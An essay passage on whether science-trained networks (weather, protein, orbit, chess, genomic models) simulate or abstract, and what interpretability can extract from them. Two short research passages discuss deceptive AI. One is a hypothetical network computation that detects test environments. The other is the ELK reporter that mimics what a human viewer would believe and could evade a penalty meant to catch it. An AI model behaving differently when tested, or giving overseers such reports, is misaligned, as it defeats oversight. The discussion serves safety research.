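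For a simulator, a compact proof measures only how well someone understands the *network*. The hand-built network with 23 parameters for the Game of Life does the same calculation at every cell, and the result depends only on whether the cell is alive and how many of its eight neighbours are, which makes 18 cases. Checking them proves that the network is right on every board, of any size, for any number of steps. A 32×32 board alone has 2¹⁰²⁴ states, so no proof could beat brute force by much more. Yet someone who has finished this proof has learned nothing about when the R-pentomino will settle.

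The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, has a related but looser goal. Its researchers want to estimate a network's average behaviour from its weights, without a proof and without extrapolating from sample runs. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* presents their conjecture that, for every type of network, some estimate of this kind does at least as well as sampling for the same amount of computation, on average over random weights. They have a method that beats sampling for simple layered networks with normally distributed inputs.

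Rule 30 shows how such an estimate could work. If coin flips set the starting row, we can prove without any runs that each later cell has a 50% chance of being 1. Sampling would take a million runs to get within about a tenth of a percentage point of that figure. So a simulator's average behaviour can be easy to work out even when its individual outcomes are hard to predict.

Trained networks are harder because training gives their weights structure, and an estimate that ignores this structure will be wrong. ARC hopes to supply the structure as "advice", and uses AlphaZero as an example. A short program can in principle recreate AlphaZero by repeating its training, but this would take far too long. The advice might therefore be a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run. The choice between an automaton's short rule and a longer catalogue of its travelling patterns is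 similar. ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial case of this.

### Explaining the network as a whole

Wolfram thinks training picks out computations that merely happen to work, so he expects such efforts to succeed only in places and never to give a "general narrative explanation" of what a trained network does. His evidence comes from very small models called rule arrays. These resemble cellular automata, except that each position at each step can use either of two rules, such as rule 4 and rule 146. A simple search changes the rule at one random position at a time and keeps the changes that don't make the result worse.

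In one experiment, the goal was a pattern that starts from a single cell and dies out after exactly 50 steps. The search succeeded repeatedly and found a different solution each time. Most of these solutions had no recognisable mechanism. A simple solution exists that needs the second rule only once, in the right place, but the search usually didn't find it.

This is decent evidence that a search that rewards only results won't produce a tidy mechanism on its own. It is weaker evidence about large networks, because real training follows gradients instead of making random changes, and it often favours solutions that generalise. When the goal is a pattern that survives for 50 steps, there is nothing to generalise to. However, Wolfram got similarly opaque results when he trained rule arrays to compute a function. Among small networks, the logic-gate network that learned the Game of Life is a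 readable circuit, while Othello-GPT is closer to a tangle of local rules. A picture may also contain a mechanism that nobody can see.

*The limited upside of interpretability*, the 2022 post that treats an advanced AI and its environment as an irreducible system, compares studying networks' circuits to the Human Brain Project, which spent large sums on simulating a brain from the bottom up and made little progress. The post favors coarse models based on sound first principles, while acknowledging that these predict only a few things. Its example is Fisher's principle, which explains why most sexually reproducing species have about as many males as females but does not predict most other traits.

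The most important reply comes from Erik, the commenter who used the example of AlphaZero's chess moves. Erik argues that researchers can study a network's fine details to learn coarse facts about it. For example, they might find a computation that seems to check whether the AI is in a test environment, and see that the AI behaves very differently when they alter the result. That would be well worth knowing, even if they could not predict a single sentence the AI would write. Erik calls this story unrealistically optimistic, and says only that irreducibility doesn't rule it out.

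Other commenters point out that networks are much easier to study than brains, because researchers can read every weight and activation exactly and repeat an experiment on identical copies. One objects that calling a system irreducible treats a matter of degree as a yes-or-no property, when some complex systems, such as those in chemistry, are fairly predictable and others, such as ecosystems, are not. The post's author replies that conclusions drawn from a network's internals may not hold once the AI is in an unfamiliar environment. That is a fair worry, but it applies to nearly all of science, including tests of the AI's behaviour.

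For a simulator, Erik's reply works better for the network than for its domain. People can read from the internals that the network applies the update rule once per pass. This coarse fact lets them predict that the network will be right about rows it has never seen, but it doesn't explain why any particular cell is 0.

### When the simulated state is in the wrong terms

The automaton in these examples is easier to interpret because the network represents it in the same terms people use. In a natural domain, a network might simulate states made up of variables that no person uses, and people could not then read even a complete record of the trajectory.

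*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from ARC, studies this problem through a story about an AI that controls a vault's machinery to protect a diamond. Part of the AI is a predictor, which forecasts what the security camera will show after a given series of actions. The owners want to know whether the diamond is still there, but they can't be sure from the video, because a thief may have put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera.

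If the predictor gets the video right by working out what happens in the room, its internal state must contain information about where the diamond is. But it may have no single variable for the diamond's location. It might instead have a variable for every position in space, recording what is there. A translator could summarize this detailed state by searching all the positions for the diamond and reporting whether it is inside the vault.

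Training a translator is difficult when nobody knows the predictor's variables. The natural method is to add a question-answering part, which the report calls a reporter, and train it on cases where people are sure of the answer. Two very different reporters would do perfectly in training. One translates the predictor's state into human terms, while the other uses only the predicted video to work out what a person watching it would believe. Their answers differ only when the video would fool a person, and those cases are not in the training data because people would have labelled them wrongly.

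Christiano and colleagues consider many ways to favour the honest translator and find a possible failure for each. One way is to penalise reporters that work with many predictors, since the honest translator depends on the details of one predictor, while the reporter that imitates a human viewer needs only the video and would work with almost any predictor. But the imitator could evade this penalty by first checking that the predictor is the expected one, and answering nonsense if it isn't. This check is easy if the predictor has a short description. A model that tracks every atom under the same few laws has a short description despite its huge number of variables.

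Probes have a version of the same problem. A probe trained on human labels may pick up what a person would conclude from the data rather than what the network has computed. This is a safety risk when people are mistaken. It would also defeat the purpose of microscope AI, because researchers would extract their own beliefs from the network and mistake them for discoveries.

Even an honest translator can only express the network's state in concepts that people already have. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* warns that low-level explanations may be hard, or even impossible, to turn into higher-level ones, and notes that physicists don't generally know whether the laws of thermodynamics follow from those of particle physics. If a simulated state contains a useful quantity that nobody has named, researchers have no terms in which to ask about it. They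 would first have to notice that some combination of the network's variables predicts its own future values unusually well, then work out what it corresponds to in the world.

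## Whether scientific models simulate or abstract

The pessimistic argument matters for microscope AI only if the models people want to learn from simulate. Experiments with automata can't show whether they do, but weather, proteins and planetary orbits are useful test cases. Networks predict all three well, and scientists know enough of the physics to specify what a step-by-step simulation would have to compute.

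### Weather forecasts without clouds

Conventional weather models divide the air into a grid and solve equations for its motion in short time steps. The German model ICON takes steps of 4.5 to 144 seconds, depending on the grid's resolution, so it can need 4,800 steps to forecast six hours ahead. GraphCast covers the same six hours in one pass through 16 main layers, so it can't be repeating ICON's steps one per layer. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) reports that trained weather networks run as much as 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than physics-based models and beat the best of them for up to 10 days ahead. Some of the difference in speed may come from different hardware.

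The butterfly effect helps show what the networks leave out. In physics-based simulations, a tiny disturbance grows fastest in storms, where water vapour condenses and releases heat. Within 6 to 12 hours, it completely changes the pattern of clouds. The differences then spread to larger and larger weather systems, until after about two weeks even the largest are unpredictable. A model that computes what happens in storms should reproduce this sequence, but one that predicts only the usual effect of storms on their surroundings lacks the process that makes tiny disturbances grow quickly.

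In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig ran ICON and six AI models from sets of five starting states that differed by a thousandth of forecasters' normal uncertainty about the current weather. In ICON's finest version, the variance of the wind across the five forecasts grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours. Pangu-Weather, which had already failed this test in 2023, and a much larger model called Aurora showed no fast growth. The other four showed some, but it came from numerical noise. The noise covered the globe instead of following the rain, and in two of the models it disappeared when Selz and Craig used ordinary processors instead of graphics chips.

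They also made the starting differences smaller and smaller. This extended ICON's forecasts, but only up to a limit of about 12 to 13 days. Pangu-Weather and Aurora had no such limit, as if perfect measurements would allow forecasts of any length.

This is good evidence that the networks don't simulate storms. ICON still showed the butterfly effect, at least qualitatively, on an 80 km grid, where its output was about as smooth as the networks' output, so smoothness alone doesn't explain the result. Selz and Craig blame the training data, which are reconstructions of past weather. These reconstructions differ from the true weather far more than the five starting states differed from each other, so the networks have no way to learn what such small differences do.

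Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, also blame the data, but they think the problem is coarse-graining, which leaves out small and fast processes. They tested this on a toy atmosphere whose exact state they knew, with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks given only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast them well and had no butterfly effect. Networks of the same design given every variable at every step showed rapid error growth, and their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

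The coarse network learned the average effect of the fast variables on the slow ones without tracking the fast variables themselves. Errors in the fast variables therefore couldn't degrade its forecasts, and errors in the slow ones grew about eight times more slowly than in the toy atmosphere.

Pangu-Weather allows a similar comparison with real weather, because its developers trained separate networks for steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran each one repeatedly and counted a forecast as skilful while its pattern of highs and lows had a correlation of at least 0.6 with the real one. The 24-hour network stayed skilful for 9.3 days and the 1-hour network for 2.0 days. Tiny differences also grew much faster in the 1-hour network, though they don't claim that this is the real butterfly effect, partly because the growth didn't follow the rain. The toy atmosphere is better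 evidence for their explanation, because the 1-hour network has to run 24 times as often and some of its extra error may be small mistakes adding up.

They also trained networks to run the weather backwards. Friction and mixing destroy information about the past, so a conventional solver run backwards becomes unstable almost at once. Yet a network trained on past weather predicted earlier weather skilfully for 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days for the matching forward network. This seems possible only because the networks learned a coarse process that is much easier to reverse than the real one.

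Step 2 of the pessimistic argument therefore looks wrong for weather. An accurate predictor doesn't have to work through the detailed steps, and trying to with the available data may make it less accurate. Sidik explains in *AI Meets Its Match* that missing the butterfly effect does little harm for now, because measurement errors still matter far more.

Newer models that produce a range of possible forecasts have not clearly fixed the problem. Chen and colleagues tested four of them from a single starting date. One, a version of NeuralGCM, began with less than a tenth of the expected variation between forecasts at scales of about 400 km and never reached the expected level. The other three began with about the right amount, so this test can't show whether they would have produced that variation themselves. But they didn't pass energy from small scales to large ones the way a physics-based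 model does.

A more pessimistic possibility is that the networks only interpolate between weather they have already seen. Record-breaking events can test this. Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues found that physics-based models forecast such events better than AI models, but *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) reports that AI models that forecast probabilities do better on record-breaking heat. Those models could still be relying on precedent. Hassanzadeh and colleagues note that weather networks can learn from similar events in other regions, so a record for one place may not be new to the network.

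### Inside the weather models

The tests of error growth use only a network's inputs and outputs. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (MacMillan and Ouellette, 2025) examines GraphCast's internal activations with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few patterns, called features, from a dictionary. This autoencoder had a dictionary of 4,096 features and used at most 32 of them at each point on the globe. It learns the features without labels, so researchers don't have to decide in advance what to look for, as they do with a probe.

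Some features followed tropical cyclones, rain belts or the daily cycle of sunlight. Two followed the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, which isn't among GraphCast's inputs. GraphCast may have inferred the ice from its effect on the weather, but it also receives the time of year, so these features may track something else that varies with the seasons. MacMillan and Ouellette point out that they showed only a correlation.

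The evidence for the cyclone feature is better because it comes from an intervention. While GraphCast was forecasting Hurricane Ida, researchers raised or lowered this one feature in the eighth layer at every step. Raising it strengthened the storm and lowering it weakened the storm, while the path stayed roughly the same. So GraphCast uses the feature, or something close to it, when it predicts how strong a storm will be. Wind and pressure also stayed in the balance that physics requires, except with the largest increase, which produced a runaway storm. That balance is harder to interpret, since later layers might have corrected an unphysical change.

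None of this shows whether GraphCast simulates *within* a six-hour step. If it did, the cyclone position it represents should move gradually along the cyclone's path from layer to layer. In *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) identified, for each layer, the feature that best matched the current positions of 205 cyclones. Up to layer 7, these features matched the current positions at least as well as the positions six hours later. From layer 8 on, they matched the later positions better. A simulation would produce this shift, but so would a network that computes the final position directly and gradually replaces the old one with it. Comparing the features with hourly positions could help to tell the two apart. Editing the features would help to test whether GraphCast uses them, which a match alone doesn't show.

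In *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding*, Beylich, Tempest and colleagues (2026) turned the activations after each layer back into weather maps for GraphCast, Aurora and ArchesWeather, which has a coarser grid and took far less computation to train. In all three, early layers mainly adjusted broad patterns and later ones added finer detail. This looks more like refining a single forecast than stepping through time. However, they trained the decoding to bring each layer as close as possible to the final forecast, so it could easily have hidden any weather states at intermediate times.

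Beylich and colleagues also decoded GraphCast's state before its main layers had run. For most variables, the error was already down to between 30% and 70% of the error from assuming that the weather won't change. At that point, no information has passed between distant parts of the globe. They suggest that the network extrapolates from its two input times and uses the location, date and hour, which would be enough to move large atmospheric waves along and predict the daily temperature cycle. Much of a six-hour forecast therefore seems to come from simple shortcuts.

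### Proteins: a fold without the folding

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Physical simulations of folding typically advance by about two femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second) at a time, so simulating a protein that folds in a millisecond takes about 500 billion steps. Structure predictors have far fewer layers than that. AlphaFold and similar networks output the finished shape, and their task doesn't require them to compute the path to it.

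They may instead have learned something about the forces between atoms and look for a shape in which those forces balance. Or they may rely on patterns left by evolution. For instance, two amino acids that touch in the folded protein often mutate together, because a change in one makes a matching change in the other useful. AlphaFold has access to such patterns because it compares a protein with its relatives in other species. Either approach would abstract rather than simulate folding, but interpreting the network would reveal something about physics in the first case and about the history of protein families in the second.

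The two explanations are hard to tell apart using natural proteins, because evolution has kept sequences that work physically. Researchers therefore alter proteins so that physics and family resemblance lead to different predictions. *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* tests AlphaFold 3 and three other networks this way, using their predictions of how a protein and a small molecule fit together. One test protein, CDK2, holds the molecule ATP with positively charged side chains that attract ATP's negative charges. Replacing the amino acids that touch ATP with glycine, which has almost no side chain, removes the main reason for ATP to bind there. A network that had learned the forces should then move the ATP or become much less confident, while one that had learned where proteins like CDK2 usually hold ATP would leave it in place. A second protein,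 MEK1, was not in any of the four networks' training data, so they can't have memorized its original structure.

A weakness of this design is that the networks always have to put the molecule somewhere, and an empty pocket of the right shape may still be the least bad place. The network's confidence is therefore at least as informative as the position it predicts.

*Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* finds, as its title indicates, that the predicted shape of the protein itself stays the same under mutations that should physically change it. It also reports failures of the networks' confidence scores. These results favour the evolutionary explanation, at least for sequences that nature would not produce. However, a network could have learned about forces and still give them too little weight when a sequence strongly resembles a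 familiar family.

MacMillan and Ouellette also cite three 2025 studies that looked inside protein language models, which are related networks that learn from sequences alone. The studies, including *InterPLM* by Elana Simon and James Zou, found that these models learn and use concepts that biologists recognise. This is more encouraging for microscope AI than the mutation tests might suggest. A pattern that holds only for natural proteins is still worth knowing, as long as people know where it stops holding.

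### Orbits: good predictions and five wrong laws

Planetary orbits are the easiest of the three cases to analyse, because people have both a shortcut and an update rule for them. The shortcut is Johannes Kepler's finding that each planet follows an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later explained this by a force proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. Newton's law can be used as an update rule to simulate an orbit step by step, but it also applies to rockets, tides and planets that disturb each other.

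Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of each planet's next position accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in positions. They then trained it a little further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, assuming that a network that already used Newton's law would need only a few examples to learn the force.

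Its force predictions were poor. Vafa and colleagues then used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits given numbers, to find the law the predictions implied. They repeated this on five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none close to Newton's. In one, the force depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of one mass. For a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found the correct law every time.

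Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer relies on piecemeal rules of thumb instead of one general law. Their experiment shows convincingly that it doesn't have Newton's law in a form that it can easily reuse. The experiment is weaker evidence about what the transformer does have, because the formulas describe its behaviour after extra training on a new task, and nobody looked in its weights for the method that predicts positions so well. The simulated planets also didn't attract each other, so every orbit was an exact ellipse and positions could be predicted without calculating a force. A transformer that had learned Kepler's ellipses would have predicted those positions very well and still failed the test.

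The training setup may even have made the force hard to detect. Vafa and colleagues rounded each coordinate to one of 7,000 values, because this worked better than using exact numbers. The values span 100 times the Earth–Sun distance, so neighbouring values are about 0.014 of that distance apart. A straight line through the Earth's last two weekly positions misses the next one by about 0.015 of the Earth–Sun distance, because the Sun's pull bends the path. This error is roughly one rounding step, and it is smaller for planets further out. With weekly data, a network would therefore have trouble inferring the force from a few successive positions, but it could still fit a curve to a long stretch of the orbit.

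*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) examines why the transformer failed and argues that its inductive biases, the assumptions built into its design and training, guide which model of the world it learns. One such assumption could be how much of the past orbit the network uses. A network given the whole past orbit only needs to fit an ellipse, but one given just the last few positions, measured precisely and at short intervals, would have to work out the planet's acceleration, which is much closer to Newton's law. Lemos and colleagues' network had far stronger assumptions because two of Newton's other laws were built into it.

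If so, the same data can produce a network that uses a shortcut or one that uses an update rule, and the builder can partly influence which. Someone who wants to extract knowledge from a network might train several with different assumptions, including some that predict slightly worse.

Vafa and colleagues found another sign that networks keep only what their task requires. They further trained networks that had learned to predict legal Othello moves, this time to output the board. The resulting boards often contained mistakes but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true board. This fits poorly with the accurate boards that probes recovered from Othello-GPT, but probes test what information is present in the activations, while further training tests what information the network most readily uses to learn a new task.

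### Coarse simulators and borrowed ones

GraphCast is an abstraction because it leaves out small, fast processes. It is also a coarse simulation, because a forecast twice as long takes twice as many passes. Someone who fully understood GraphCast would know how to get from one coarse state to the next, in up to 36.7 million parameters' worth of detail, but would still have to apply that step 40 times to make a ten-day forecast. The parts they could take away from it are more likely to be the variables GraphCast uses and the simple shortcuts within each step.

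NeuralGCM combines a conventional solver for large-scale air movements with a neural network that supplies the effects of clouds, radiation and other processes the solver can't resolve. Since people wrote the solver, any discovery would have to come from the network. But the network may partly be correcting the solver's errors, much as the adjusted starting conditions for GraphCast partly corrected GraphCast's errors.

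A system can also leave the simulation to a separate program, as when a language model sets up a run of ICON and reports the result. Its forecasts could be excellent even if its weights encoded nothing about the atmosphere beyond what is needed to operate ICON.

| How the system predicts | Example | What a reader might learn | Work for a longer forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | Kepler's ellipse | The shortcut itself | Hardly any more |
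| Coarse simulation | GraphCast | Useful coarse variables and how they change | One pass per six hours |
| Built-in solver with learned parts | NeuralGCM | The effects of unresolved processes | More solver steps |
| External simulator | A language model that runs ICON | How to set up and interpret a run | A longer run of ICON |

Researchers can usually find out easily whether a system contains a solver or calls one. Telling a shortcut from a coarse simulation within a single forward pass is harder, as the studies of GraphCast's layers show.

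### What more computing power would change

In Finzi and colleagues' experiment with rule 54, more computation seems to have turned a network that recognised patterns into one that ran the rule. A bigger weather network with the same data and goal is less likely to start simulating storms, because the data leaves out most of the atmosphere's state and forecasters mainly reward accuracy at large scales.

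Better data could change this, but it isn't clear where that data would come from. Selz and Craig doubt that even a very detailed reconstruction of past weather would be enough, because it would still contain large errors. Training on a long, fine-grained run of a conventional model might work in theory, since the model's state is known exactly. But the network would then learn to imitate that model instead of the atmosphere, and people reading its weights would mostly recover the equations already written into that model.

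Much more precise measurements would also give developers a practical reason to make a network represent storms. According to Selz and Craig, the butterfly effect becomes the main source of forecast error once uncertainty about the current weather falls to about a tenth of today's level. A network that ignores storms would then be overconfident about its forecasts.

Cheaper computing can also lead a field to use more abstract models. Climate researchers now run global simulations at a resolution of kilometres, average the output to around 100 km, and train networks on the averages. The more simulations they can run, the more examples the networks have for learning a coarse description. These networks could be good candidates for microscope AI, because researchers can check any regularity they find against the original simulation.

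Whether a protein model simulates or abstracts depends more on the question people ask than on the computing power available. A network that simulates folding has no advantage for someone who wants only the final shape. But studying how a protein misfolds, or how long folding takes, requires information about the folding path, and researchers might train a network on simulated paths once enough of them exist. That network could well be a coarse simulator like GraphCast.

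With orbits, researchers could cause the change deliberately by letting the planets attract each other. An ellipse would then be only approximately right, and its error would grow with the length of the forecast. Training transformers of different sizes on such systems would show whether they keep adding corrections to the ellipse or switch to something like Newton's law. It would also show how much computation they need before they switch.

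## What microscope AI can still deliver

If a model reaches its answers by calculation alone, people have to form any concepts themselves. Chess players have had one such system, the endgame tablebase, since the 1980s. They also have AlphaZero, whose network learned to judge positions by playing against itself. Comparing what people have learned from each gives some idea of how much that learning depends on what is inside the system.

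### Learning from a complete table

An endgame tablebase covers every position that can arise with a particular small set of pieces. A program builds it backwards from checkmate. It marks all the positions where one side is already mated, then those where the other side can give mate in one move, then those where the defender can't avoid being mated next, and so on until it finds no new ones. The finished table gives the result of every position under perfect play, usually with the number of moves it takes, but it contains no general principles such as "drive the king towards the edge".

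A tablebase is only a partial stand-in for a simulator because it is a lookup table. A simulator has to run for every new starting state, whereas a tablebase already stores the results, which should make it easier to learn from. Five pieces can be placed on a chessboard in at most 64⁵, or about a billion, ways, and a computer can go through them all. It could never go through the 18 quintillion possible rows of a 64-cell automaton.

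In the early 1980s the computer scientist Ken Thompson computed the table for two bishops against a knight. Chess writers had believed since 1851 that the defender could draw by reaching a certain set-up. The table showed that the bishops generally win, in at most 66 moves. Surveying the table's answers had produced new knowledge about chess.

Thompson's table didn't teach anyone how to win the ending. John Roycroft, an authority on endgame studies, tried to master it using the table and had only limited success. The table gives the best move in any position but no reason for it, and a person may see no difference between a move that wins in 41 and one that wins in 42. Grandmaster John Nunn later analysed more than twenty such tables in three books, published between 1992 and 1995. So a strong player can turn tables into advice, but it takes years of work.

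Researchers made the task easier by giving up perfect play. In *Learning Long-Term Chess Strategies from Databases*, Sadikov and Bratko (2006) proposed dividing an endgame into stages with different objectives. For each stage, a program uses the table to learn a formula for scoring positions, then applies it when searching through possible moves. They wanted play that reaches its goals reliably, as a human expert's does, even if it takes longer than necessary.

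Matej Guid, Bratko and colleagues went further with bishop and knight against a lone king, a win that can take 33 moves and that many players never learn. Their program learned rules from the tablebase and picked out positions where the rules failed, and a chess expert explained those positions. These explanations then constrained the next set of rules. The result was an ordered list of goals, and a player pursues the highest one reachable within a few moves. A person can learn the list and use it without the tablebase.

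The expert supplied many of the concepts, though, and the table mainly showed where those concepts failed. This division of labour would also work with a simulator if people already have some ideas about the domain, but it would be much harder if nobody has any.

### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's concepts

With AlphaZero, the concepts can come from the network. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) took cases where AlphaZero's search ranked one line of play above another and looked for a direction in the network's activations that gave higher readings along the preferred line. Each direction was a candidate concept, unnamed but illustrated by a set of positions that showed it especially well.

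Most directions found this way are useless, so the team filtered them with two tests. For teachability, they took a weaker version of the network that did not yet play the relevant moves, trained it on some of the positions illustrating a direction, and tested it on others. If the network didn't improve, they dropped the direction. For novelty, they checked whether positions from human games could account for the direction as well as positions from AlphaZero's own games. If so, people probably knew the idea already.

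Four grandmasters then worked through positions illustrating the remaining concepts. They first solved some without help, then saw AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new positions for the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set. In the journal version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) add that all four were current or former world champions, and call the study preliminary and small.

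Schut and colleagues' result is the most direct evidence so far that people can learn something from the internals of a network that plays better than they do. The study had only four participants, too few to show how large the effect is. Practice alone might also have helped. Measuring that would require a control group of grandmasters of similar strength who solve the same positions without seeing AlphaZero's solutions.

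The grandmasters learned from examples rather than a stated rule. What they learned still counts as transferable insight, because they applied it to new positions without AlphaZero. But it is harder to check than the list of goals for bishop and knight, because nobody can compare an unstated idea with a tablebase to find its exceptions. A grandmaster may also have learned a slightly different idea from the one in the network.

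*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) suggests where the unfamiliar ideas might be. It examines a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level. Human concepts, such as control of the centre, could be read from its early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but from its deeper layers with only 50% to 65%. The paper describes the deeper representations as alien. That may be right, but a network could also drop a human concept because it has finished using it. Low accuracy for human concepts therefore indicates where to look for unfamiliar ideas, but a method like Schut and colleagues' would still have to find them.

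Researchers can also compare learned judgement directly with exhaustive calculation in small endgames. In *On the Road to Perfection*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2021) used tablebases to count the wrong moves that Leela Chess Zero makes in three- and four-piece positions, with and without search. Natural science rarely has such a complete record of correct answers, so a researcher who extracts a concept from a protein model can't look up all the cases where it fails.

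### A biomarker for Alzheimer's disease

The interpretability company Goodfire credits its methods with a medical discovery. Its *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, published in January 2026, examines Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter network that Prima Mente trained on human DNA. Dying cells release fragments of DNA into the blood, and a classifier built on Pleiades can detect Alzheimer's disease from these fragments. The researchers wanted to know what the classifier was using, and expected it to be methylation, the pattern of small chemical tags on DNA, which earlier work had linked to the disease.

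Probes could read both methylation and fragment length from the last layer. The team then used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into features and estimated how much each one affected the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine tracked fragment length.

Fragment length reflects how cells package their DNA. DNA is wound around protein spools, with about 147 base pairs (the letters of DNA) on each spool and short linkers in between. Fragments are typically about 167 base pairs long, which is the length on one spool plus a linker. An excess of shorter fragments could mean that diseased cells package their DNA differently.

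To test the idea without Pleiades, the researchers calculated seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidates. They kept the 11 that proved useful in at least 90 of 100 resamplings of the training data, and combined them in a simple weighted formula. They then tried it on 25 people from a separate group:

| What the simple classifier uses | AUROC | 95% interval |
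|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Estimated cell types | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All of these | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

AUROC is the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy person, so guessing would score 0.5. The formula for fragment length probably does better than guessing, but the evidence that it beats methylation is weaker because the intervals overlap a good deal. The samples were also small, with only 81 people in the group used to build the classifier.

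If the result holds up, it delivers what microscope AI promises, because a laboratory could calculate the 11 measures without running Pleiades. Goodfire's claims about novelty are harder to accept in full. Its *Life Sciences* page calls the result the first major finding in the natural sciences from reverse-engineering a foundation model, meaning a large model trained on broad data for many later uses. But researchers had already compared fragment lengths in Alzheimer's patients and healthy people. *Advancing Personalized Medicine in Alzheimer's Disease*, from April 2025, found medians of 167 and 165 base pairs in two groups of 35, with no significant difference. The review *Circulating Cell-free DNA Fragmentomics Detection and Beyond* cites an exploratory study that did find a difference, with lower concentrations of fragments around 166 and 500 base pairs in patients. Goodfire's detailed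 report makes the more careful claim that nobody had applied such patterns to Alzheimer's *systematically*. That systematic application and the particular set of 11 measures do seem to be new.

Independent studies only partly confirm Goodfire's result. *Genomic and fragmentomic landscapes of cell-free DNA in aging and disease* reports that fragmentation patterns detected Alzheimer's in a study of 645 older people. This supports the general idea in a much larger group, but the study used a wider range of fragment characteristics and did not test Goodfire's formula. Cancer researchers were also extending these methods to other diseases without using interpretability. *Cell-free DNA fragmentomes for noninvasive detection of liver cirrhosis and other diseases* covers 1,576 people, some with neurodegenerative conditions, although its main classifier is for liver disease. Johns Hopkins Medicine's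 *AI-Based Liquid Biopsy May Detect Liver Fibrosis, Cirrhosis and Chronic Disease Signals* (2026) presents that study as the first systematic use of the technique outside cancer. So biologists might well have found the Alzheimer's signal soon anyway. Interpretability made testing it a higher priority, and Goodfire describes the contribution as a way of choosing among hypotheses.

The signal may also have little to do with the disease. Goodfire warns that fragment length could reflect how researchers collected the samples. The review reports that in healthy people, the share of short fragments rose within 30 minutes of a meal and fell by two hours. If patients and controls ate at different times before giving blood, a classifier could detect that difference. The formula ranks regions against each other within each person, which should remove changes that affect the whole genome equally, but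 not changes that affect some regions more than others. The combined classifier scored only 0.51 on people with Parkinson's disease, which favours a real signal because it shows that the classifier doesn't just detect poor health.

A network can also contain a lot of biology that people already know. Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* discusses features in a genomic model from the Arc Institute, including features for concepts such as the alpha-helix, a common shape in proteins. Finding familiar concepts is a useful check on the method, because researchers can tell whether it got them right. The method adds to biology only when somebody finds a feature that matches no known concept and shows in the laboratory what it represents.

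Pleiades and AlphaZero's network both recognise patterns, so neither shows what people could get from a pure simulator. The options for such a model are to recover its rule, to experiment with the model, or to train another network that lacks the resources to simulate.

### Recovering an unknown rule

Reading out the update rule is worthwhile when nobody knows it. Researchers first have to find which activations hold the state of the process and which part of the network advances it. They then fit a short formula or table to pairs of successive states, and it has to predict new cases about as well as the network does. Finally, they edit the state inside the network and check that the next state changes as the recovered rule requires.

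Suppose a network forecasts an unknown elementary automaton four steps at a time. Each output depends on nine cells, so a researcher can record the output for all 512 possible patterns. A computer can then apply each of the 256 possible rules four times to every pattern and keep the rules that match the recorded outputs, which takes at most 131,072 comparisons.

More than one rule may match. For example, rule 51 reverses every cell at each step and rule 204 leaves every cell unchanged, so both return the original row after four steps. A network trained on three steps would distinguish them. If each cell depended on seven cells instead of three, there would be 2¹²⁸ possible rules, far too many to try. The researcher would then need to find the intermediate rows inside the network, because the rule table can be read directly from a single step.

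This example barely needs interpretability, since the inputs are the complete state and anyone can choose them. Looking inside the network matters more when part of the state is hidden, as when a network forecasts a lake's chemistry from a few sensors. The network must estimate what the sensors don't measure, and the rule may make sense only in terms of those hidden quantities. Finding them is likely to be most of the work.

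Extracting a rule from a network can fail because the network never learned one consistent rule. The transformer trained on planetary orbits gave a different force law for each of five samples, and LifeGPT applied Conway's rule with exceptions on sparse boards. A short formula fitted to such a network may describe neither the network nor the world, so it needs testing against both.

### Running the simulator as a laboratory

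Rule 184, the automaton that models traffic, shows how people can learn from a simulator's outputs. Take a ring of 100 cells and run the rule from many random starting rows, with a different number of cars each time. Wait 50 steps for the traffic to settle, then count how many cars move at each step:

| Cars on the ring | Cars that move at each step |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10 |
| 30 | 30 |
| 50 | 50 |
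| 70 | 30 |
| 90 | 10 |

With up to 50 cars, every car moves. Beyond that, the number of moves equals the number of empty cells, because a car needs a gap to move into. Someone can notice this without looking inside the simulator. They can then predict the long-run flow on a ring of any size from the number of cars alone, without running the simulator again.

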